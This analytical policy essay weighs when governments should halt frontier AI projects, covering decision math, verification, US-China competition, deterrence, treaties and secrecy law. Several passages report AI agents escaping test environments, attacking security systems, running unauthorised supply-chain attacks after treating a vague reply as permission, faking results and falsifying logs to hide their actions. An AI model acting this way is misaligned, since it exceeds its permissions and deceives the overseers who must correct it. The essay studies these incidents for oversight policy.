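The advice of 27 June looks poor under the decision rule, even allowing for hindsight. Stopping one test run would have caused very little loss and prevented almost all the harm that run could still do. With C that small and e close to 1, a small p would have been enough to justify stopping it. The pause in early July also caused little loss, but OpenAI used it to repair the flaws it knew about. Agents that had already looked for one way out were likely to look for another, and the repairs alone gave no evidence that they would stop looking.

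OpenAI later built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding security systems that an agent might attack instead of doing its work. Without commercial safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack these security systems in 56 percent of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI got the opposite ranking from a different simulation, with the cyber filters off. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others install, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as permission. AISI cautions that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation.

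Both results can be right, because the two tests used different temptations. But a regulator who saw only OpenAI's result would have lowered p for the new model, and one who saw only AISI's would have raised it.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That many incidents can't be explained as a single freak accident. Estimating the probability of such an incident would also require knowing how many tasks agents had completed without trouble.

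### Unbounded losses and precaution

The $500 billion loss in the example is large but limited. Some people think the worst outcome of AI is human extinction and that no sum can represent it. If L is infinite, any p above zero justifies a halt, whatever it costs. But then any chance that the halt itself leads to extinction, perhaps by giving a more careless developer the lead, is an equally good reason not to halt, so the rule no longer gives an answer.

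A huge but finite L works better. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. With e at 0.1 and C at $2 billion, a halt would be worth its cost if p were above one in 4 million. A regulator couldn't determine from any test or incident whether p is one in a million or one in 10 million, so the decision would rest on theory and judgement. Every later model would also meet a threshold that low, so C would no longer be $2 billion but the cost of stopping the whole field. If e is zero, a halt isn't justified however large L is, because it prevents nothing.

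Irreversible harm is a better argument for caution than infinite harm. Officials can lift a mistaken halt, but they can't recall stolen weights or bring back people who died in an attack. So waiting is valuable if they learn something in the meantime, and the $0.67 billion in the example is the price of that wait. The argument weakens as the halt gets longer, because staff leave and customers find other suppliers.

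The precautionary principle has a mild version and a strict one. The mild version, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The decision rule is compatible with this, since it can justify a halt when p is only 2 percent. Under the strict version, the developer must prove that a model is safe before continuing. This has some appeal because the developer knows the model best and can pay for the tests. Taken literally, however, it would rule out every model, since even one that passes the test in the example has a p of 0.23 percent. Legislators would still have to set a threshold for p. But when evidence is missing, as it usually is for a new model, the developer would lose rather than the government.

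### Disputed probabilities and interested witnesses

Nobody can observe p directly, and sensible people may have very different estimates of it. They only need to agree on whether it is above or below break-even. Suppose one official puts p at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent, with e at 0.1 and break-even therefore at 4 percent. If the model passes the test, the worried official's estimate falls to 1.2 percent and both would let it run. If the model fails, the sceptic's estimate rises only to 0.9 percent, so they still disagree. The officials should know before they pay for the test that it can settle their dispute only if the model passes.

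Evidence from a competitor deserves less weight, but it may still justify a halt. Suppose a rival reports 90 percent of real dangers but also raises the alarm about 30 percent of harmless models. Its report raises p from 2 to 5.8 percent, which still justifies a halt when e is 0.1. If the rival would raise the alarm about 60 percent of harmless models, p rises only to 3 percent, which is too low to justify one. With a jailbreak report like the one Amazon made in June, officials can try the jailbreak themselves to see whether it works, instead of guessing at motives.

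Developers have the opposite incentive, so their bad news is more believable than their good news. Outside investigators can correct for this only if they are free to look where they want. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that some decisions about the text were affected by their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review future investigations and to be allowed to run the models and study the training data. A clean report from investigators with that much access would justify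 lowering p further than a clean report from an investigation whose limits the developer had set.

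## What a halt reaches and what it leaves running

In June, Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. Stopping a whole project takes longer. The state must also end training, stop any running agents, account for every copy of the weights, preserve the records and keep hospitals from losing a service they depend on. Each job requires different people to cooperate.

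### Carrying out a halt

Customers reach a closed model through the developer's servers or through a cloud company that resells it, so a halt requires both companies to switch it off. Neither can switch off a copy running elsewhere, such as the version of Claude Gov installed for the Pentagon, so whoever runs that copy must do it. An order that cuts off only customers still lets the developer's own employees use the model.

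Training stops when engineers end the job. Officials have a harder time confirming this, because the same data centre may be training one model while serving customers with another. They need an inspector inside or honest records from the building's owner. They also need to word the order carefully. A ban on all training would have kept Anthropic from building the classifier that repaired Fable 5.

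An agent can make no further decisions once the developer cuts it off from its model, but programs it installed keep running, and passwords it stole keep working until somebody changes them. The owners of the affected systems therefore have to help, and they may not know anything is wrong. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions Australia's claim that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Even if the developer had stopped that agent, the portal's owners would still have needed to find out what it had taken.

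To secure the weights, officials need the developer and every cloud company that stores or runs the model to list their copies. The lists should include backups, versions saved during training and variants that researchers made for experiments. Even an honest developer can miss a copy, and the lists won't include any that were stolen.

Investigators will want logs of what the model did and what the staff knew about it. The developer holds most of these logs and has a motive to destroy some if it expects a lawsuit. Agents can also tamper with logs. Reuters, as relayed by VOA, reported that the agents at Hugging Face falsified logs to hide what they were doing. A second set of records, held by a cloud supplier, would help. A hasty cleanup can do as much damage as deliberate tampering, because wiping a compromised machine removes the evidence along with the intruder.

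To protect essential services, a government needs customers to say which of their systems would fail without the model. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed on, so many users could switch to those, though a weaker model may not do the same work. Lutnick took two weeks to approve a list of trusted organisations. A government that drew up such a list before an emergency could exempt those organisations on the first day, but this would leave the model running in more places.

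### What remains after a perfect halt

Even if all of this works, other American companies can continue their own projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public a month after Fable 5, even with the delay the White House had asked for. If the two models were roughly equally capable, a permanent ban on Fable 5 would have kept that level of capability off the American market for about four weeks.

The halted company's researchers also keep what they know, and work in the field continues to reduce the computing their methods require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a competitor could match the halted model with about a third as much computing after one year and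 a ninth after two.

A halt cannot stop the use of model weights that have already been published. An American order can affect a laboratory in Beijing only through the chips and American services that the laboratory uses.

### How far behind the others are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months. The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the cyber skills of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

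China's lag behind the US in AI may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts it at up to nine months, compared with a September estimate of three to six for open-weight models, and attributes the change to tighter American rules on renting chips abroad and better defences against distillation. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a contrary finding by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3 percent in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. But that is the gap on a single benchmark, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, and it can't be converted into months.

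*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. The private results have their own bias, because testers often access Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. Most of these estimates of the lag fall between four and nine months.

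Suppose the United States had permanently banned Fable 5 in June and no other company had sold anything similar. An open-weight model would match its cyber skills around the turn of the year if the lag is six to seven months, or in March 2027 if it is nine. If Commerce had waited until September, three months after the release, the shorter lag would have left only three or four months before the open-weight equivalent arrived. This catch-up is the main reason *e*, the share of the loss that a halt prevents, can be small even when the company obeys completely.

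A halt can also slow the followers, because they learn from the leader. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Developers cannot distil a model that is switched off. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a follower advances partly through its own research and partly through what spreads from the leader. The second source shrinks as the follower gets close, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its raw lead suggests. That helps if the whole American frontier pauses, but if only Anthropic does, Chinese developers can learn from OpenAI instead.

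### The race argument

Kupor objected to a slowdown on the grounds that adversaries would carry on, MeriTalk reported. With lags this short, they could soon be ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to negotiate with.

Amodei, who wants slower progress but no pause, set a limit on the slowdown in his September essay: democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead as large as possible, and wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it negotiates with China about safety. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from measures that hold them back.)

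On this view, a country can use its lead to make time for safety work. Eighteen days is about a tenth of a six-month lead, and the June order used up less than that because it left Anthropic free to keep training. A country with a six-month lead could stop for several repairs of that length and still be ahead, but it would lose its lead if it alone paused for several years.

No one has said how much of its lead over China the US could give up. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* how she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None of them had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead was always better. She thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological, since Americans keep describing China as catching up while evaluations keep showing it months behind.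 She has a point. If officials would reject a pause however large the lead, they must have some other reason for rejecting it. They could answer her by saying how large a lead would be enough for them to accept one.

People who make the race argument also assume that China would carry on regardless. Chinese officials have warned about the threats AI poses to security and governance, and Xi Jinping has said that AI must always remain under human control. These statements are easy to make, and Chinese companies have kept releasing stronger models, so they are weak evidence that China would stop. But the United States has never offered to halt if China did, so there is also little evidence that China would refuse.

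Chip controls could make a pause safer by widening the American lead over China. Reuters reported that the developer of the GLM models had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware. On 16 November the Commerce Department went further and restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Robert Lea, the analyst behind the Bloomberg Intelligence figures, doubts that such restrictions work, because Chinese researchers have learned to get more out of domestic hardware. The controls also strain relations with China, whose foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the November rule three days before the two presidents met to discuss AI and other topics. An American government that wants a long halt needs China to be either far behind or in agreement, and chip controls help keep China behind but make agreement somewhat harder.

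### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that can't persuade a rival to stop its AI project might sabotage the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this and propose a system of deterrence based on it. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

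The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is that a state in sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, so its rivals, knowing this, would disable the project before it succeeded. If each state expects this response, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. Under MAIM, states threaten to attack before a rival finishes its project, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack.

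The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies first find out what a rival is doing. Insiders or hackers then quietly spoil its training runs. If that fails, the state can openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally attack them with missiles. To keep this from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps clear to each other in advance, to build large data centres away from cities, and to let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

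Detecting a rival's progress may be the weakest part of the plan. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much and satellites can't detect it. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and attack without cause. It might also miss a real breakthrough and lose the race it was trying to prevent.

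Speed and secrecy make both errors more likely. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and many laboratories could contribute to it. Each side fears that the other is about to strike, which gives it a reason to strike first. Spying on a rival's laboratory also looks a lot like stealing its technology, and the spies may do both.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures can turn this impulse into deterrence. This is a good reply to people who consider MAIM too dangerous to encourage, but it doesn't help much with the problem of observation. OpenAI took days to recognise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, even with full access to its own computers, and a foreign intelligence service would have to do better with far less access.

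Knowledge and backup copies can survive a successful strike, just as they can survive any other halt. The attacker gains time, perhaps a lot if the rival can't replace the chips, but the rival then has a strong reason to hide its next project.

### A draft agreement to stop everywhere

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues on its technical governance team published a draft treaty. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition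 that eventually covers the whole world.

The draft limits training according to the number of computing operations a run uses:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval, and inspectors monitor it.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would apply only above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

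Verification begins with finding the chips, which is feasible because AI chips are specialised, few companies can make them, and frontier training needs thousands of them. Governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections to find existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors at these facilities would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access, because tamper-resistant monitors built into the chips are still in development.

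*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the same tasks, assuming that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. It adds the task of proving that the results of a model's safety evaluation are authentic, which the draft's training limits don't cover.

Counting chips isn't enough if algorithms keep improving. At a threefold gain each year, 16 chips could do the work of 48 after one year and 144 after two. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it is possible. They would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes verification harder, such as methods for spreading training across many small sites. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. The number of people able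 to contribute to this research is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands, so identifying them is at least possible.

This looks like the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't detect an idea that a researcher has at home and keeps secret. The ban also needs a boundary between forbidden and permitted research, which is hard to draw because work on understanding a model can also help to improve it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses verification but deliberately leaves the boundary for others to define.

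Under the draft, if a country breaks the agreement, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage its project, as in MAIM, but inspectors would have looked first and the parties would have agreed in advance what counts as a violation. That should reduce false alarms, though a country outside the agreement would still be hard to observe.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They answer that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. They also concede that no government is ready to sign, and propose starting with transparency measures and building up from there.

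The MIRI draft proposes a halt that could last for decades, which may be difficult to sustain. In Gan's model, two countries can keep a pause going as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither of them more than it gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing, so a secret project can reach the frozen frontier faster each year, and the other side has less time to respond. In one numerical example, the pause holds for 18.9 months, or 25.5 if both sides do matched and verified safety research, or 31.8 if the cost of monitoring halves. These durations depend on the assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. The draft would slow the loss of response time by tracking new chips and banning research on better algorithms, but this would stop working if either measure failed.

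The draft also concentrates on training, because it assumes that governments will act before anyone has built a dangerous model. Its designers say that if a model can already do catastrophic harm when people merely use it, governments would have to control use as well, which needs more intrusive inspections. Since the draft was written, OpenAI has rated two released models Critical in cyber. That rating doesn't make them catastrophic, but a treaty signed now would have to specify what happens to models like these.

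### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China have so far agreed to nothing close to a halt. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which name the dialogue differently. It is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one.

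Bessent described the aims of the US-China AI dialogue in a November speech. The two sides would promptly warn each other about serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Global Times' *Xi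 meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

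The incident channel is the most concrete result, and it could matter in a halt. If an American AI agent escaped into Chinese computers, a quick warning could help China contain it and reassure Beijing that it wasn't under attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on when to notify each other. In the United States, a federal reporting requirement is still only a topic on the Super Intelligence Force's list.

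## How secrecy affects the decision

Without a federal reporting requirement, American officials mostly learn what developers choose to tell them. More than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team knew that test agents were reaching the internet, and no federal AI law required the company to tell anyone.

Developers and governments both keep secrets. A government can hide its evidence and reasons from the public, and the people who run a classified program can hide the program from most of the government.

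### How secrecy leads to wrong decisions

Company secrecy mostly makes a government too slow to act. Officials who never hear about a bad test result will underestimate p, the probability of danger, and let the project continue. Sometimes secrecy makes them act too readily instead, because cautious officials may assume that a developer that won't share evidence of its safeguards has none. Officials can also halt the wrong model, cutting off customers' access to it while the company's staff use a stronger one that nobody outside has heard of.

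When the state hides its reasons from the public, its mistakes last longer. Lutnick's unexplained letter to Anthropic left outsiders unable to check whether the halt was justified. Secrecy can also protect a decision to continue, because if government testers find a serious danger in a model the military wants, officials can withhold the result and nobody else will know to object.

A classified program is the hardest to stop, because almost everyone who knows about it either works on it or approved it. It can also lead officials to misjudge other projects. An official who orders a company to switch off a model without knowing that an intelligence agency runs its own copy will overestimate e, the share of the harm that the halt prevents.

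### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some information about an AI project should stay secret, such as where the developer stores the model's weights and who has access to them. A thief could use it to steal the weights, which nobody could then take back. A halt can increase the risk of theft if officials make the developer list every copy and then keep the list on a badly protected computer.

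Officials may also need to withhold the method that makes a model dangerous. If they published a working jailbreak to justify an order, people could try it on every similar model still on sale. This risk is usually a reason to delay publication rather than withhold the method permanently. Security researchers, for example, routinely give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it.

The argument that secrecy slows a race is weaker. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies might stop releasing their best models or information about them, which could "cool" the competition. Rivals would have nothing to copy and no announcements to respond to. But in this scenario the companies keep quiet to put all their effort into reaching artificial general intelligence first. The race would continue at full speed while looking calmer from outside, and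 a foreign government that couldn't see what was happening might assume the worst.

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. Suppose officials have misread a test, and each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of noticing. Two reviewers would catch the mistake 51 percent of the time, and ten would catch it 97 percent of the time. If each reviewer had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the material, going from two to ten would raise the chance of a leak from about 1 percent to about 5 percent. With these invented numbers, the extra reviewers are well worth the added risk if the material is a test result, but perhaps not if it is the model's weights. But reviewers from the same agency tend to miss the same things, so ten of them may do little better than two.

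Evidence that nobody outside has challenged can be much weaker than it sounds. Only a lawsuit revealed how little the Pentagon had written down to justify calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That lawsuit also shows that a company can go to court even when the executive doesn't have to publish its reasons, though the Cato Institute argues otherwise. But a court may not rule before a halt ends. Judge Lin didn't rule on the early March designation until late August, and the June halt lasted only 18 days.

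### Models that stay inside the company

Stix and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect companies to keep more of their best models for internal use. They reason that AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that could do their work might earn a developer more by speeding up the developer's research than by serving customers. Selling access would also help competitors.

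Stix and colleagues had little evidence in April 2025 that this was already happening. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it and had a voice-copying tool, Voice Engine, for over a year before making it public. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These delays don't show that anyone was hiding a danger. OpenAI said it spent the six months making GPT-4 safer, and Stix and colleagues praise its caution with Voice Engine.

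Stix and colleagues' concern about safeguards has held up better. Developers often experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request because nobody has trained them to refuse harmful ones. An internal model may also have access to the company's code, its computing clusters and even the systems that monitor it. In 2025 Stix and colleagues had to call this speculative. A year later, the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was running without the filters that customers get.

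Under one proposal, a company would write a report on a model's abilities, test results and safeguards before its own staff start using it, and share the report with selected government agencies. In exchange, the government could help the company with security and energy supplies. Two bodies within the company would also supervise such models and decide who may use them for what. The report to the agencies matters most for a decision to halt a project, because the internal bodies would answer to the company they supervise.

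Stix and colleagues also read more than 20 enacted and proposed laws and found that "deploy" could usually be interpreted to include internal use. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties still begin mainly when a company releases a system, and that governments lack basic knowledge of what companies run internally.

California's SB 53 is the main American exception. It requires large developers to send risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

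California defines a critical incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get round controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count. The law also exempts incident reports from public-records requests. This is sensible for details that could help a thief, but it means the public learns little more than before.

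### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person able to tell the government what a report leaves out. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they reasonably believe that the developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer without safety duties who finds the same danger gets much less protection under the law. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

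Federal law protects some disclosures too. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects employees from liability for giving a trade secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. Staff at publicly traded companies, which now include Anthropic, are also protected when they report securities fraud. But a dangerous training run may be legal, in which case neither protection helps much.

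The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues of both parties, would fill this gap. It would protect people who report that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. It would also protect those who report security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups back the bill, and Grassley says restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI workers from coming forward. The bill went to committee in May 2025, and a year later the bill-tracking page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on wtfvote.us listed no further action. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it has until January 2027 to pass.

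A whistleblower may know only some of the facts or have a grudge against the company, but officials don't need to believe the whole account to act on it. A credible report could justify asking for the records or suspending a model for a short test, even if it would be poor grounds for a permanent halt.

### The "born secret" rule

American officials normally classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, but the Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for nuclear information. It treats all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, or using that material for energy as Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. The rule applies as soon as someone has the idea, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document, so people call such information "born secret".

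The government tested the rule in court in 1979, after the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only public information, and he wanted to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of an important debate. In March, Judge Robert Warren stopped the magazine from publishing the technical parts.

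In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), Judge Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by steering it away from dead ends, though he conceded that nobody could build one in a basement. He relied on a "disparity of risk". A wrong ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war, while a wrong ruling against the magazine would infringe its freedom of speech, which a later court could restore.

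Judge Warren also turned down a suggestion that he appoint a panel of experts, because he thought it would only add to the opinions he already had. That decision looks worse in hindsight. In May a researcher working for the defence found reports with similar design information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where officials had put them by mistake. Warren still refused to lift the injunction.

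The government gave up after other publications printed the secret, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) had dismissed the case on 1 October without deciding whether the rule was constitutional.

Warren's argument would apply easily to AI. He gave a lot of weight to L, the size of the possible loss, and he was right that delay alone can be valuable. But his injunction delayed publication by only about six months, and he had no reliable way to estimate how much that would slow a country that wanted a bomb. A judge asked to suppress a paper on AI training would face the same problem, with far more people in other countries working on the same methods.

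### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government suppress inventions outside the nuclear field as well. The patent office screens each application and sends the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent (Federal Register, 2025). An order lasts a year in peacetime, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. An inventor who knowingly breaks it risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

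*Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table from the Federation of American Scientists, shows 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted only 40. None of the 356 was a "John Doe" order, the patent office's term for one imposed on a private inventor. In fiscal 2025 the total rose to 6,543 and there were 18 John Doe orders, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video about the system. Most orders therefore seem to cover work with some connection to the government. The government hasn't released its current criteria, so outsiders can't tell how many of the inventions deserve secrecy.

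Inventors can ask for compensation, but they have to prove a loss. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains that this is difficult because inventors need customers or investors to show what an invention was worth, and the secrecy order forbids telling them about it. James Constant, whose invention the government had kept secret, persuaded a court in 1980 that lost financing and licences could count as damage. After a trial, he got nothing because the court found his evidence speculative.

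### Whether these laws could cover AI research

The Atomic Energy Act covers AI only where it overlaps with nuclear work. If a model produced a usable bomb design, the design would be Restricted Data, and a developer that knowingly passed it to a foreign government could be committing a crime. The Act would not cover a general improvement in training methods, however dangerous the resulting model.

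The Invention Secrecy Act could apply to a training method, but only if the developer filed for a patent, and frontier companies can keep their best methods as trade secrets instead. A secrecy order would restrict whom the developer could tell about the method, but would not in itself stop the developer from training models with it. An order might therefore keep a dangerous technique from rivals while the company that invented it kept using it.

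Congress could write a born-secret rule for AI, but the rule would not bind a laboratory in China, and Congress would struggle to define what should be secret. Few people outside the weapons program need to know how to design a hydrogen bomb, whereas the methods used to build a dangerous AI model are mostly the same as those used to build a harmless one. A rule broad enough to cover the next breakthrough would also make criminals of university researchers.

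A takeover would make it much simpler for the government to keep the research secret. If it controlled a laboratory's weights and research, it could probably use the ordinary classification system, which covers information under government control. Staff would then need security clearances, and most of the foreign researchers would have to leave. The government would have access to information the company had previously hidden from it, but would withhold that information from the public.

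### Total Information Awareness

Congress once closed an alarming data program, but the closure was less final than it looked. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began developing Total Information Awareness (TIA) to find terrorists by searching government databases and people's personal records for suspicious patterns. John Poindexter, a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal under Ronald Reagan, ran the program. DARPA was spending $137.5 million on the component projects in fiscal 2003 and another $10 million on combining them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*.

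In September 2003 Congress cut off funding for Terrorism Information Awareness and closed Poindexter's office. Senator Ron Wyden, a leading opponent, said in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) that "the lights are out". Congress also banned any successor program anywhere in the federal government.

But the same section of the law had an exception, which the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) prints in full. Intelligence agencies could still pay for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for counterterrorism, as described in a classified annex. They could use these tools only for military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who weren't US citizens. EFF (2003), a digital-rights group, warned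 within ten days that the work would continue under a "black budget" with little public accountability.

In February 2006 Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the most important components of the Total Information Awareness program had moved to a research group housed at the headquarters of the National Security Agency. One was the prototype that tied the whole system together. The projects had new names, but their funding was intact, often under the same contracts.

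Congress had written the exception, and at least some of its members knew what was in the annex, so this was not simple defiance of Congress. But most legislators and nearly all of the public could reasonably have believed Wyden. Harris's report doesn't show that the agencies broke the limits on using the tools against Americans, but outsiders had no way to find out whether they had.

One clearer loss is the "privacy appliance" that DARPA had been paying the Palo Alto Research Center to develop. It would have sat between government analysts and a commercial database, hidden people's identities and kept a permanent record of every search. Harsha (2006), in *Total Information Awareness*, says that this work lost its funding. Harsha, who lobbied for computing researchers, had opposed a ban and argued that its supporters had only driven the research underground. Jim Harper, a privacy campaigner,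 made the fair reply that programs are easiest to stop while they are small. The ban stopped the open program, and the law limited what was left, but some of the technology survived without the research that might have made it safer.

An AI program could continue in secret after a public order to shut it down. Officials who still wanted the capability could ask for an exception on national security grounds, and the people and files could then move to an agency that doesn't disclose its work. Opponents would stop campaigning because they thought they had won. A public shutdown reduces the danger only if somebody checks what happens to the people and files.

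### How an audit could have found the projects

The existence of the exception was public from the start, but there was no way to follow individual projects. Congress could have required DARPA to list every TIA contract, contractor and piece of software on the day the program closed. A year later, an auditor with access to classified budgets could have used the contract numbers to check who was paying for each item, even if the projects had been renamed.

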